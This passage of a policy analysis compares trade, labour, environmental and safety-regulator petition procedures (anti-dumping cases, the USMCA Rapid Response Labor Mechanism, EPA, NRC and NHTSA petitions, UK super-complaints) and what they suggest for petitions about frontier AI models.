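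In *Why are so many antidumping petitions withdrawn?*, Prusa found that even petitions with little chance of success, which he called "nuisance" suits, bring large gains to both domestic and foreign firms. Suppose the chance of a duty is 10%. The petitioner would expect to break even from litigation and the exporter to lose $2.5 million. If they both raise their prices instead, the petitioner might gain $3 million and the exporter $1 million. Both would then be better off than if nobody had filed, entirely at their customers' expense.

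Competitors who agree to raise prices normally break antitrust law, but Staiger and Wolak explain that American law exempts agreements that settle an anti-dumping petition. The exemption does not cover direct conversations between the companies about prices or quantities, so they usually negotiated through the Commerce Department.

Prusa's model implies that petitioners should withdraw every petition, but they don't. Zanardi's *Antidumping law as a collusive device* (2004) develops a version in which petitioners withdraw only some petitions, depending on the two industries' bargaining power and what it costs them to coordinate. In the example above, the companies would litigate if arranging the deal cost them more than the $7 million they stood to gain. That could easily happen when dozens of exporters in several countries have to agree.

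### The effect of filing alone

A petition can reduce imports well before anyone imposes a duty or signs an agreement. Staiger and Wolak examined every American anti-dumping investigation of a manufactured product between 1980 and 1985 and measured how imports and domestic output changed at each stage. They estimated the decision to file together with its effects because import surges make petitions more likely, which would otherwise distort the results.

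They found that imports during an investigation fell by roughly half as much as they would have under a duty. Importers had reason to be cautious, since they would owe any duty on goods that arrived after a preliminary finding of dumping. Exporters could reduce the eventual duty by raising their prices, and cutting prices during the investigation would have strengthened the case against them. Suspension agreements reduced imports about as much as duties did.

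Unlike Prusa, Staiger and Wolak found little sign that withdrawn petitions restricted trade after the case ended. Steel accounted for many of the withdrawals in their sample, and some of those followed deals between governments to limit steel exports, so the results may depend on how a study treats that industry. I put more weight on the effect of the investigation itself, which has a clear mechanism, than on either estimate of the effect of withdrawals. All of these figures come from the 1980s and may not hold today.

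### Weak petitions and harassment

A procedure that requires the government to respond to every qualifying petition is open to abuse. In another study, Prusa pointed out that American industries face no penalty for filing "frivolous" cases, and argued that this makes them more likely to file just to harass their rivals. Commerce's methods could also lead it to find dumping when a company's average price was the same in both countries.

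Staiger and Wolak distinguished "outcome filers", who hope to win a duty, from "process filers", who mainly want the investigation to disrupt imports. Most of the pattern fitted outcome filers, since industries were more likely to petition when they had the kind of evidence of injury that the ITC looks for. But some petitions seemed to be filed only for the investigation. For example, if a duty would be worth $2 million a year to a petitioner, and an investigation had half the effect on imports and so half the benefit, a year-long investigation might be worth $1 million. That could cover the petitioner's legal fees even if it were certain to lose the case.

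Retaliation is another motive. Blonigen and Bown (2003) describe how Canada's steel industry filed cases against American steel in 1992 and 1993, apparently in response to American cases against Canadian steel that had begun in June 1992. They also cite Prusa and Skeath, who found a worldwide pattern of filings between 1980 and 1998 consistent with tit-for-tat.

The law has several screens against weak petitions. The support thresholds prevent one company from filing against the wishes of most of its industry. Commerce checks the petition before opening a case, and the ITC can end the case after 45 days. Petitioners must certify that their facts are accurate, and knowingly false statements are a crime. This is what Lupia and McCubbins call a penalty for lying, and it doesn't apply to honest mistakes. The cost of a case also deters petitioners who have little to gain.

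These screens work only moderately well. The support test measures how many producers want a duty, which is weak evidence that they deserve one. At the preliminary stage, the ITC relied heavily on the petitioner's own information and let through 86% of the products in Staiger and Wolak's sample. The cost of petitioning mostly filters out small companies, including some with good cases.

About 69% of petitions have succeeded in recent decades, which suggests that most are not baseless, although the standard of injury is low and several of Liu's interviewees thought the law favours petitioners. Harassment is probably a real but secondary problem. An authority could reduce it by deciding weak cases faster, since a petitioner who files for the effects of the investigation itself gains only while it is open.

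### When the public is the injured party

A bad anti-dumping settlement causes financial losses, mostly to buyers. In a safety case, the public could bear a physical risk, and the two companies would have little reason to reduce it if they bargained in the same way.

Suppose that an AI developer petitions against a rival's new model, which threatens the public with $100 million in expected harm, and that the two companies expect the same results from litigation as before: +$5 million for the petitioner and −$10 million for the rival. They consider two settlements:

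| Settlement | Harm prevented | Value to petitioner | Cost to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough testing and fixes | $80 million | $1 million | $8 million |
| A short delay to the release | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |

The public would be much better off with the testing, but the petitioner would reject it because it expects $5 million from litigation and testing is worth only $1 million to it. Both companies would accept the delay, which lets the petitioner bring its own model to market first and leaves $90 million of the expected harm in place. A campaign group that cared about the whole harm would insist on the testing, but it could not file under a support test based on market share.

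The authority's power to reject a bad deal is therefore important. Commerce has to consider the public interest before it accepts a suspension agreement, and AI companies that offer commitments under the EU AI Act must satisfy the European Commission. Neither safeguard helps much if the petitioner can privately agree to drop the case. US anti-dumping investigations normally end when the petitioner withdraws, but the Commission can continue an EU one if stopping would be against the EU's interest.

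## Labour and environmental complaints under trade agreements

Section 301 and anti-dumping petitions mostly serve companies and workers who are losing business to foreign competitors. Some trade agreements also let private parties complain about how a foreign country treats its own workers or environment. The strongest of these procedures is the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). A Mexican union can use it to petition the US government about a single factory in Mexico. If the factory does not fix the problem, its goods may lose their tariff benefits.

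### How the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism works

The mechanism covers only the rights to organise and bargain collectively. For decades, many Mexican employers signed contracts with compliant unions that their workers had never chosen, which helped keep wages low. Mexico reformed its labour law in 2019 so that workers could vote on their unions and contracts by secret ballot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), some members of Congress doubted that ordinary disputes between governments would be enough to enforce labour commitments and wanted a procedure aimed at individual workplaces.

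Almost any person, group or government can send a petition to a committee co-chaired by the USTR and the Labor Department. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The USMCA* lists an email address for petitions. Petitioners do not have to show an economic interest, as they do under Section 301. ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker from a trade association for compliance professionals, describes a petition that two dismissed workers filed in October 2025 about Corporación de Occidente, a tyre maker in Jalisco. The USTR took up their case 29 days later. The committee also runs a hotline for confidential tips, and the government can open a case without a petition.

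The committee has 30 days to review a petition. It must decide whether the mechanism covers the workplace and whether there is "sufficient, credible evidence" of a denial of rights, as Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* explains. The workplace must be in manufacturing, services or mining, which excludes farms, and its products must cross the border or compete with imports.

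If the petition passes, the USTR asks Mexico to review the case. The USTR can also immediately suspend "liquidation", the final calculation of customs duty on the factory's goods. The goods can still be imported, but importers cannot be sure how much duty they will owe until the case ends, so the factory's customers have a reason to want a quick settlement.

Mexico has 10 days to agree to a review and 45 days from the request to complete it. If its Labour Ministry finds a denial of rights, the two governments consult for 10 days and try to agree on a plan for fixing the problem, called a "course of remediation". The plan is an agreement between governments, although the company has to carry out most of it.

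If the governments cannot agree, the United States can ask for a panel of independent labour experts, who may inspect the factory. If the panel finds against the factory, the United States can withdraw the factory's tariff benefits or impose penalties on its goods. After repeated violations, the United States can refuse the goods entry. It must lift the sanctions once the two governments agree that the factory has solved the problem.

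### The Tridonex case

One of the first petitions concerned Tridonex, a car parts company in Matamoros, Mexico. The AFL-CIO filed it on May 10, 2021, with the campaign group Public Citizen, the independent Mexican union SNITIS and a second American union. They alleged that Tridonex had fired workers who tried to leave the established union for SNITIS.

On June 9, the last day of the 30-day period, the US government asked Mexico for a review. By August 10 it had reached an agreement directly with Tridonex, whose parent company was based in Philadelphia. Tridonex promised severance and six months of back pay to at least 154 dismissed workers. It also promised to let workers choose their union without coercion, strengthen its Covid-19 precautions and support employees who could not come to work.

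Tridonex seems to have kept its main promises. USTR (2024) reports that the company paid every dismissed worker at least nine months' wages, a total of more than $600,000, or about $3,900 each. The USTR had an interest in reporting a success, but the union election result is harder to dispute. In February 2022 the workers chose SNITIS by 1,126 votes to 176.

The threatened loss of tariff benefits was large compared with the cost of settling. At an ordinary tariff of 2.5%, a factory exporting $50 million of car parts a year would owe $1.25 million a year without those benefits, about twice what Tridonex paid the dismissed workers.

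### What the petitions have produced

The USTR had counted 51 cases by October 28, 2026, including 14 that year, according to Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026). It announced three more in November, bringing the total to 54 by November 19. All concern workplaces in Mexico, and about half involve the car industry.

The US government does not publish the number of petitions. Rethink Trade, a programme of an advocacy group, found through a freedom of information request that 56 were filed in the first five years, one of which the filer withdrew. The government opened 37 cases over the same period. Roughly two-thirds of petitions therefore appear to have led to a case, though the government initiated some of the cases itself. It also doesn't publish its reasons for rejecting petitions, so a union preparing one cannot learn from earlier failures.

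American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) summarises Rethink Trade's findings. Of the 32 cases that had concluded by mid-2025:

- nearly two-thirds led to the reinstatement of workers whom the company had dismissed over union activity
- seven gave the petitioning union access to the workplace
- five led the company to commit to recognising the petitioning union and bargaining with it

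Half of the 32 cases ended during Mexico's initial review, without a formal plan between the two governments. It is unclear whether such a case counts as a first violation when the United States later decides on penalties for a repeat offender. Formal plans are less common. The governments announced their fourteenth plan, at Corporación de Occidente, in early October 2026 and another, at the Peñasquito mine, three weeks later.

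Panels had ruled in only three cases by October 2026. The first panel found that it had no jurisdiction over a dispute at the San Martín mine. In August 2025, the second found a denial of rights at Atento Servicios, a call-centre company, and in March 2026 the third found a "severe" denial at the Camino Rojo mine.

The USTR said in July 2025 that the mechanism had benefited nearly 45,000 workers and produced more than $6 million in back pay and benefits. That averages about $133 per worker, so most of the 45,000 must have benefited in some other way, such as by getting a fair union vote. Mexico has over 5 million manufacturing workers, so the cases had reached fewer than 1% of them.

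Brookings gives better evidence of lasting gains. In 11 of the 32 concluded cases, workers won a new union, a new or revised collective agreement, or both. Eight agreements in the car industry covered 21,348 workers and raised wages by an average of 8.5%, when annual inflation was 5.5%. Some of that increase would probably have happened without the mechanism. Brookings concludes that the mechanism has worked better than earlier labour provisions in trade agreements, but has helped too few people.

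Other assessments are less favourable. Spiegelman (2024) reported in *Analysts* that two analysts called the early praise for the mechanism "premature" in January 2024. Rethink Trade found that most cases opened since 2023 had not produced a new union or collective agreement, and that neutrality statements and training sessions, two of the most common remedies, had not always changed companies' behaviour, citing Atento as an example. Workers at VU Manufacturas, a car parts maker already facing bankruptcy, went through two cases and then lost their jobs when the company closed the factory.

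Cases can also slow down after the first deadlines. At Akwel Juárez, a union petitioned on October 24, 2024, the USTR asked Mexico for a review 29 days later, and Mexico found a denial of rights 45 days after that. The governments did not close the case until September 2026, 23 months after the petition. By then the company had reinstated three workers and paid severance to six. The USTR requested panels on Pirelli and on Bader, a company based in León, in December 2024. Almost two years later, ICPA had found no final public result for either.

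### The 2026 joint review

The USMCA required its three members to review the agreement on July 1, 2026. The United States declined to renew it in its current form, but USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026) confirmed that it remained in force. It will run until 2036, with a review every year, unless the members renew it or one of them withdraws.

The mechanism's legal text has not changed. Labour became a formal topic in the US-Mexico talks in July, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told senators that the harder labour questions would probably need more work in 2027, and that some of this might involve Congress. Unions want to extend the mechanism to farms and to other rights, such as protection from child labour, while industry associations want clearer procedures and a larger role for companies.

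Funding may matter as much as the agreement's text in the meantime. The Trump administration ended labour assistance projects in Mexico and cut funding to the Solidarity Center, an American organisation that supports independent unions abroad. The Labor Department later announced $23 million for labour law enforcement in Mexico. Filing by email costs little, but workers still need to know the mechanism exists, collect evidence and keep a union going while the case is open.

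### The petition against Guatemala

In an older case, the petition could only target a government. In April 2008, the AFL-CIO and six Guatemalan workers' organisations filed a petition with the US Labor Department under the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. They claimed that Guatemala was failing to enforce its own labour laws, including when employers punished union members.

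The Labor Department accepted the petition and reported serious weaknesses in early 2009, but the US government did not request formal consultations until July 2010. It asked for an arbitration panel in 2011. In 2013 Guatemala signed an 18-point plan to improve enforcement, the kind of negotiated commitment the unions had hoped for, and the United States paused the case. The United States resumed it in 2014 after deciding that Guatemala had not done enough.

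The panel ruled against the United States in June 2017, more than nine years after the petition. The agreement prohibited a sustained or recurring failure to enforce labour laws, but only if the failure affected trade between the member countries. The panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting 74 workers at eight workplaces. But it also required evidence that the failures had given employers a competitive advantage, and it found sufficient evidence for only one company. A single instance could not be a sustained or recurring failure, so the claim failed.

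There was no appeal. Even a victory would have given the unions only indirect leverage, because the agreement's main penalty was a fine of up to $15 million a year on the Guatemalan state, not on the employers who had dismissed the workers. The fine would have gone into a fund for improving labour conditions in Guatemala.

In disputes between governments under the USMCA, a panel must now presume that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade, unless the accused government proves otherwise. In a Rapid Response case, the United States does not have to show that the denial of rights affected trade, only that the mechanism covers the workplace.

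### Environmental submissions

North America's environmental complaint procedure is open to almost anyone but has very little force. It began in 1994 under NAFTA's environmental side agreement and continues in revised form under the USMCA. A person or organisation in any of the three countries can file a submission with the secretariat of the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, a joint body in Montreal, alleging that a government is failing to enforce its environmental law.

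The secretariat checks the submission and decides whether to ask the government for a response. It can then recommend a "factual record", a detailed public account of the matter, but can prepare one only if at least two of the three governments agree. The record contains no ruling on whether the government broke the law and leads to no penalty. Under NAFTA, two governments also had to vote to publish the record, but under the USMCA it is published automatically unless two governments object.

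In the Metales y Derivados case, the owner of a lead smelter in Tijuana abandoned the site in 1994, leaving thousands of tonnes of toxic waste near a residential neighbourhood. A San Diego environmental group and a local residents' committee filed a submission in 1998. The factual record, published in 2002, described the contamination and the Mexican authorities' failure to contain it, but did not oblige anyone to clean up the site.

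Residents kept campaigning, and in 2004 the Mexican authorities agreed to a clean-up, which they finished by 2009. The record probably helped by giving the residents an official account that the government could not easily dismiss. It is hard to say how much, because years of protests and press coverage also put pressure on the authorities.

### Which differences matter

| | Rapid Response Labor Mechanism | Central American agreement (Guatemala case) | Environmental submissions |
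|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | One workplace | The state | The state |
| **Deadlines** | 30 days for the US government's review and 45 for Mexico's | Weak in practice; nine years from petition to ruling | Limits on most steps, but governments must vote for a factual record |
| **Sanction** | Loss of tariff benefits, penalties, and exclusion for repeat offenders | A fine on the state | None |
| **Proof** | Credible evidence to open a case; a denial of rights for a panel to find a violation | A recurring failure to enforce the law that affected trade | Enough to justify a factual record; no ruling on a breach |

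The negotiators changed all four features at once, so no one can tell from the record how much each one contributed. The Guatemala complaint failed because of the standard of proof, since the panel accepted that the government had not enforced court orders. The choice of target probably matters most for getting a settlement, because the company that would lose its tariff benefits can also reinstate the workers.

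However, targeting individual workplaces can leave wider enforcement problems unresolved. A 2026 letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin, cites a 2025 finding that Mexico was still not effectively enforcing its new labour laws. The finding came from an expert board that Congress had set up to monitor Mexico's labour reforms. Dozens of settlements with individual companies had not fixed the system that was supposed to make such petitions unnecessary.

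The mechanism also depends on a rule that both governments already accept. A claim against a Mexican workplace must be based on Mexican legislation that meets the USMCA's labour standards, and a version for foreign AI developers would need a similar rule that the governments involved had agreed on.

### Sovereignty, one-sidedness and protectionism

Mexican officials have objected that the mechanism intrudes on their country's institutions. A union leader quoted in Vanguardia said the government regards it as invasive, and Brookings reports that Mexico has been asking for more evidence and wants the United States to use the mechanism only as a last resort. In the San Martín case, Mexico argued that a labour conflict dating from 2007 belonged in its own courts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Mexico Will Address Labor Violations at Auto Facility*.

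Supporters can reply that Mexico agreed to the procedure, conducts the first investigation itself and applies its own law. The San Martín ruling also showed that Mexico could win. Still, the threat of sanctions gives the United States influence even when Mexico disagrees. In January 2026, Mexico concluded that Corporación de Occidente had not denied its workers' rights, but Mexico later agreed to a plan to give twelve dismissed workers either reinstatement with back pay or severance.

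The complaint that the mechanism is one-sided is harder to answer. The United States can raise a case about any covered workplace in Mexico, but Mexico can challenge an American workplace only if it is already subject to an enforced order from the National Labor Relations Board, which means the employer has already lost a case at home. Mexico has never used the mechanism against an American workplace. Canada and Mexico have a separate arrangement with a similar restriction, and Canada and the United States have no such arrangement.

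Some members of Congress defended these conditions in 2019 as "important safeguards". The conditions could also be defended on the grounds that American workers can already complain to their own labour board, but Mexican workers have labour courts too, and the United States does not treat those courts as a reason not to intervene. The Mexican car industry's association wants Mexico to be able to file cases against its neighbours, according to Opportimes' *Industrial policy in the USMCA includes the MLRR*. Unions also want the mechanism to apply fully to the United States and Canada, according to Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026). The three governments have not changed the rule.

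The third objection is that the United States uses workers' rights to protect its own industries. Statements by American officials make this plausible. The Labor Department says the mechanism puts "American workers first". In September 2026, when the USTR opened a case about Yokohama's tyre factory in Coahuila, it mentioned the recent closure of the company's plant in Virginia and the loss of nearly 600 American jobs.

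But Mexican unions file many of the petitions, and Mexican workers receive the back pay and reinstatement. A factory can also end a case by respecting rights that Mexican law already guarantees, whereas a protective tariff applies regardless of how an employer treats its workers. Brookings notes growing criticism that the mechanism has neither narrowed the wage gap between the two countries nor prevented the loss of American manufacturing jobs, so it has not been very effective protection.

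The risk of unfair pressure is greatest before anyone has established the facts. In November 2026 the USTR opened a case about MadoBox, which makes boxes for avocado exporters in Michoacán, after a union alleged that it had dismissed workers for union activity. The company said it had cut jobs because avocado exports had fallen, according to The Rio Times' *Mexican Box Maker Blames Layoffs on Avocados* (2026), and exports had dropped sharply. The United States still suspended the final customs accounting for MadoBox's goods, since opening a case requires only credible evidence of a violation. If MadoBox is telling the truth, its customers will face weeks of uncertainty over layoffs that had nothing to do with union activity.

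## Petitions and complaints to safety regulators

A domestic safety regulator can make rules for a whole industry and enforce them without negotiating with a foreign government. In the United States, a private party can ask a regulator to make a new rule or to enforce an existing one against a named company. Courts treat a refusal to make a rule very differently from a refusal to enforce one, so a filer should decide early which to request.

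### What a court will review

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading case on enforcement, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the FDA had refused. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its budget, its chances of winning and its other priorities, much as a prosecutor does, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess the result.

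A filer can overcome the presumption if the statute sets out when the agency must enforce. The Court also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency refuses to act because it wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, or when it neglects its duties so badly that it has in effect abandoned them. Few filers have won on these grounds.

Refusals of rulemaking petitions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) are easier to challenge than refusals to enforce. The Supreme Court explained in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that they are less frequent, more often involve legal than factual questions, and require a public explanation from the agency. The Court still described this review as "extremely limited". A judge will not decide whether the rule is a good idea, but can reject an explanation that has little to do with what the statute requires the agency to consider.

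An agency can also avoid a reviewable refusal by not answering at all. The APA lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed" if the law requires that specific action. Most courts apply the factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), including whether Congress set a timetable, whether human health is at stake, and what other work the agency would have to postpone. A court that finds the delay unreasonable normally orders the agency to answer by a certain date but lets the agency decide what the answer is.

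A petitioner who wins a lawsuit over an agency's delay may still not get a lasting rule. Two environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 2007 to ban the insecticide chlorpyrifos on food. In 2015 a federal appeals court called the EPA's delay "egregious" and ordered it to respond. The EPA denied the petition in 2017, lost in court in 2021 and banned the insecticide on food that August. In 2023 a different appeals court struck down the ban.

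A group that expects to end up in court should usually ask for a rule. But a rule takes years to make and normally covers only future conduct, so it may not help with a dangerous product that is already on sale.

### The greenhouse-gas petition, 1999–2026

The petition behind *Massachusetts v. EPA* is probably the most consequential rulemaking petition in American history. The main dates are:

- **October 1999:** nineteen organisations, led by the International Center for Technology Assessment, ask the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles
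- **September 2003:** the EPA refuses
- **April 2007:** the Supreme Court rules against the EPA by five votes to four
- **December 2009:** the EPA finds that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare
- **2010:** the EPA issues its first greenhouse-gas standards for cars, starting with model year 2012
- **February 2026:** the EPA rescinds the finding and repeals the vehicle standards

The EPA gave two main reasons for its refusal in 2003. It said the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over greenhouse gases, and that regulating them would be unwise anyway, partly because it might weaken the President's position in climate negotiations. The Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and that the EPA's policy reasons were irrelevant to whether the gases endanger the public.

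The petitioners also needed standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury and is harder to establish than the right to petition. Twelve states had joined them, and the Court based standing on Massachusetts' loss of coastline to rising seas. An AI safety group worried about a future catastrophe might struggle to show a comparable injury, so a state could be a valuable ally in court.

The petitioners waited just over ten years for the finding. The EPA took nearly four of those years to deny the petition, about the time between ChatGPT's launch and autumn 2026. If a frontier AI petition took as long, the resulting rule would probably be about models that companies had replaced long before.

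The EPA reversed the finding much more quickly, proposing the repeal in July 2025 and announcing the final rule less than seven months later, on February 12, 2026. National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026) gives April 20 as the effective date. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*, the repeal covered every federal greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles from model year 2012 onward.

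The EPA's reasons were mainly legal. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains that the agency again denied having authority to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. The agency relied partly on two newer Supreme Court decisions. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a "major question" of great economic or political importance, and *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

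Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued on February 18, and a coalition led by four state attorneys general followed in March. In April, sixteen groups also petitioned the EPA to reconsider the repeal, a request much like the one campaigners made in 1999. The Climate Litigation Database shows that on October 5 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal during the litigation or to put the case on hold. The court has not yet ruled on whether the repeal is lawful.

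The EPA has since proposed to rescind a similar 2015 finding about power plants, using arguments from the vehicle repeal. A coalition of 27 states, counties and cities opposed that proposal in November, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Revised Attempt to Eliminate Climate Pollution*, 2026).

The petition still achieved a great deal, because federal standards applied to more than a decade of new cars. But a rule that begins with a petition is as easy to repeal as any other, and the petitioners have no special right to have it kept.

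### The fluoride petition

Congress gave petitioners much stronger rights under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Anyone can petition the EPA for a rule to control a dangerous chemical, and the EPA has 90 days to grant or deny the request. If it denies the petition or misses the deadline, the petitioner has 60 days to sue. When the request is for a new rule, the judge hears the evidence afresh without deferring to the EPA. If the petitioner shows that the chemical more likely than not presents an "unreasonable risk", the court can order the EPA to start making a rule.

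In November 2016, Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and other opponents of water fluoridation used this procedure to ask the EPA to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water. The EPA refused within the 90 days. After trials in 2020 and 2024, Judge Edward Chen found in September 2024 that fluoride posed an unreasonable risk at 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level that federal health agencies recommend. He ordered the EPA to respond to the risk but did not require a ban. The American Dental Association continued to support fluoridation at that level. E&E News' *EPA's bid to toss fluoride ruling faces judges' skepticism* described the decision as a rare case of a judge ruling against an agency's science.

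The EPA appealed, and on May 21, 2026 the appeals court set the decision aside. The plaintiffs attached the ruling to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). After the first trial, Judge Chen had paused the case for a year and a half to await new research, including a federal review of fluoride's effects on the brain. Both sides later asked him to decide on the evidence from the first trial, but he insisted on seeing the review and held a second trial. The appeals court said that choosing the evidence was the parties' job. It told him to rule on the first trial's record alone and to reconsider whether the plaintiffs have standing.

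Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* calls the ruling "important, but narrow" because the court did not decide whether fluoridation is dangerous. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Connett, pointed out that the EPA had not challenged the finding of risk on its merits (E&E News, *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*). Justice Elena Kagan gave the plaintiffs until October 18, 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *No. 26A179*, 2026).

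The EPA answered within three months, as the deadline required. The court case meant to make that answer meaningful had taken nine years by May 2026, and the judge must now decide it on evidence from 2020. Evidence that old would be nearly useless in a dispute about frontier AI, because the leading language model in 2020 was GPT-3. A petitioner could file again with newer evidence, but that would restart the process.

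The petitioners may still get some of what they want through politics. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of fluoridation who became Health Secretary in 2025, took notice of the 2024 decision. In spring 2025, the EPA began a new review under a different law. WaterWorld's *EPA advances expedited fluoride health assessment under Safe Drinking Water Act* reports that the review could lead to changes in the federal limit on fluoride in drinking water, currently 4 milligrams per litre.

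In 2018 the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization petitioned the EPA under the same Act to make companies report their use of asbestos. The EPA refused, lost in court in 2020, and agreed in a 2021 settlement to make a reporting rule, which it issued in 2023.

### Nuclear and vehicle petitions

Under 10 CFR 2.206, anyone can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to modify, suspend or revoke a nuclear plant's licence. The NRC must then open a proceeding or explain its refusal in writing "within a reasonable time". Federal appeals courts have applied *Heckler v. Chaney* to these refusals and declined to review them, so the NRC's decision is final in nearly every case.

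A petition can still have an effect if the filer knows something the regulator has missed. In August 1995 George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, and a campaign group petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Galatis alleged that the company had routinely moved all of one reactor's hot fuel into the storage pool, in violation of its licence. The NRC's investigators largely confirmed his account, and the agency granted part of the petition in December 1996. By then the reactor had shut down for refuelling, and it never restarted. Press coverage and other safety problems at the plant added to the pressure.

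Few outside groups could have discovered what Galatis knew. Employees of AI developers could likewise supply information that outsiders lack, although they would risk their jobs and might be bound by confidentiality agreements.

Vehicle safety has a similar procedure with a firmer deadline. Any interested person can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate a possible defect, and the agency has 120 days to grant or deny the petition. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons, but an appeals court held in 1988 that judges could not review such a denial.

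One of these petitions led to a safety commitment from a major company. In October 2009 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to investigate fires in older Jeep Grand Cherokees, whose fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle. The agency opened an investigation in August 2010, long after the deadline. In June 2013 it asked Chrysler to recall about 2.7 million Jeeps. Chrysler publicly refused, but after talks with the government it agreed to recall about 1.6 million and to offer inspections for the others. The main repair was a trailer hitch to protect the tank in low-speed crashes. The Center for Auto Safety considered this repair inadequate.

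Two years later, Chrysler's successor company signed a consent order, a binding settlement with NHTSA, over its handling of 23 recalls, including the Jeep recall. It accepted an independent monitor and penalties of up to $105 million, and promised to offer many Jeep owners extra money to trade in their vehicles. The petition started the Jeep investigation, though it did not cause all of these outcomes. The company denied that the vehicles were defective, but it had a reason to negotiate because it did not dispute NHTSA's power to order a recall.

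### British super-complaints

The United Kingdom gives some consumer groups a right to complain about a whole market, even if no company has broken the law. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a designated body such as Which? or Citizens Advice can file a "super-complaint" with the Competition and Markets Authority when a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers. The authority must publish a response within 90 days saying what action it will take, if any, and why.

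The government decides which organisations qualify, based partly on whether they represent consumers and have the expertise to prepare a good complaint. This makes frivolous filings less likely and probably helps the authority trust the complaints it receives. It also excludes new or unpopular groups and gives the government some control over who can criticise its regulators.

In March 2011, Which? filed a super-complaint about travel companies that added surprise charges for paying by card. The Office of Fair Trading, which handled these cases at the time, responded in June and opened an investigation. A year later, twelve airlines agreed to include debit card charges in their advertised prices. The process took about sixteen months, far less time than any of the successful American cases above.

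In September 2016, Which? made another super-complaint, about bank customers whom fraudsters had tricked into transferring money. The Payment Systems Regulator at first declined to make banks repay the victims and worked with the industry instead. This led to a voluntary repayment code in 2019, and repayment became mandatory for most such payments in October 2024.

A reasoned reply can also be a refusal. The Office of Fair Trading rejected a 2009 super-complaint from the Campaign for Real Ale about contracts that required pubs to buy beer from their landlords. The group challenged the decision in a tribunal, and the Office agreed to reconsider, but it reached the same conclusion in 2010.

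The Online Safety Act 2023 extended this kind of complaint to online services regulated by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Groups that meet published criteria can complain about features that present a "material risk" of significant harm, before any harm happens. That wording would suit frontier AI well, but the Act mainly covers services such as social media and search engines, and would not let anyone complain about how a developer trains a model.

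The four procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | Who can file | Deadline for a reply | Court review of a refusal | How often regulators grant requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-substances petition | Anyone | 90 days | A fresh hearing of the evidence for new rules | No official rate; the EPA has denied most |
| Nuclear enforcement petition | Anyone | "A reasonable time" | Almost none | Very rarely |
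| Vehicle-defect petition | Any interested person | 120 days, sometimes missed | Almost none | No official rate; apparently a minority |
| UK super-complaint | Designated bodies | 90 days | Ordinary judicial review | No official rate; many lead to further work by the regulator |

The last column needs to be read with some caution, because an American petitioner asks for a particular rule or investigation, while a British regulator can satisfy a super-complaint with a market study or a recommendation to ministers.

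### How often petitions succeed

The available studies suggest that most petitions to safety regulators fail. In 2017 the inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) audited the handling of 38 enforcement petitions from the previous four fiscal years and found that none had led to an order against a licence holder. Some of the petitioners may have had weak cases, and the NRC sometimes fixes a problem without granting the petition. But people have little reason to prepare a careful petition when four years of petitions have produced no orders.

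Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti's *Citizen Petitions* (2016) examined FDA petitions filed between 2011 and 2015 that could have delayed the approval of a competing drug, usually a cheap generic version. Brand-name drug companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA rejected 92%. Companies filed 39% of the petitions within six months of their patent or other exclusive right expiring.

These companies may have had good reason to file even if they expected to lose. A drug with annual sales of $1 billion brings in about $2.7 million a day, so a petition that held up a competitor for a single day could pay for itself. Staiger and Wolak found the same motive among some anti-dumping petitioners. Congress had already tried to remove this motive for drug companies in 2007 by forbidding the FDA to delay a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public health. Petitions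 about AI models would need a similar rule, or a developer could use them to slow its rivals.

Wildlife petitions tend to be better founded, as the Congressional Research Service's overview suggested. In *Citizen Involvement in the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2012), Berry Brosi and Eric Biber compared roughly 900 species and found that the ones proposed by outsiders, through petitions or lawsuits, were on average more threatened than the ones the government chose itself. They were also more likely to conflict with development, which may be why the government had overlooked them.

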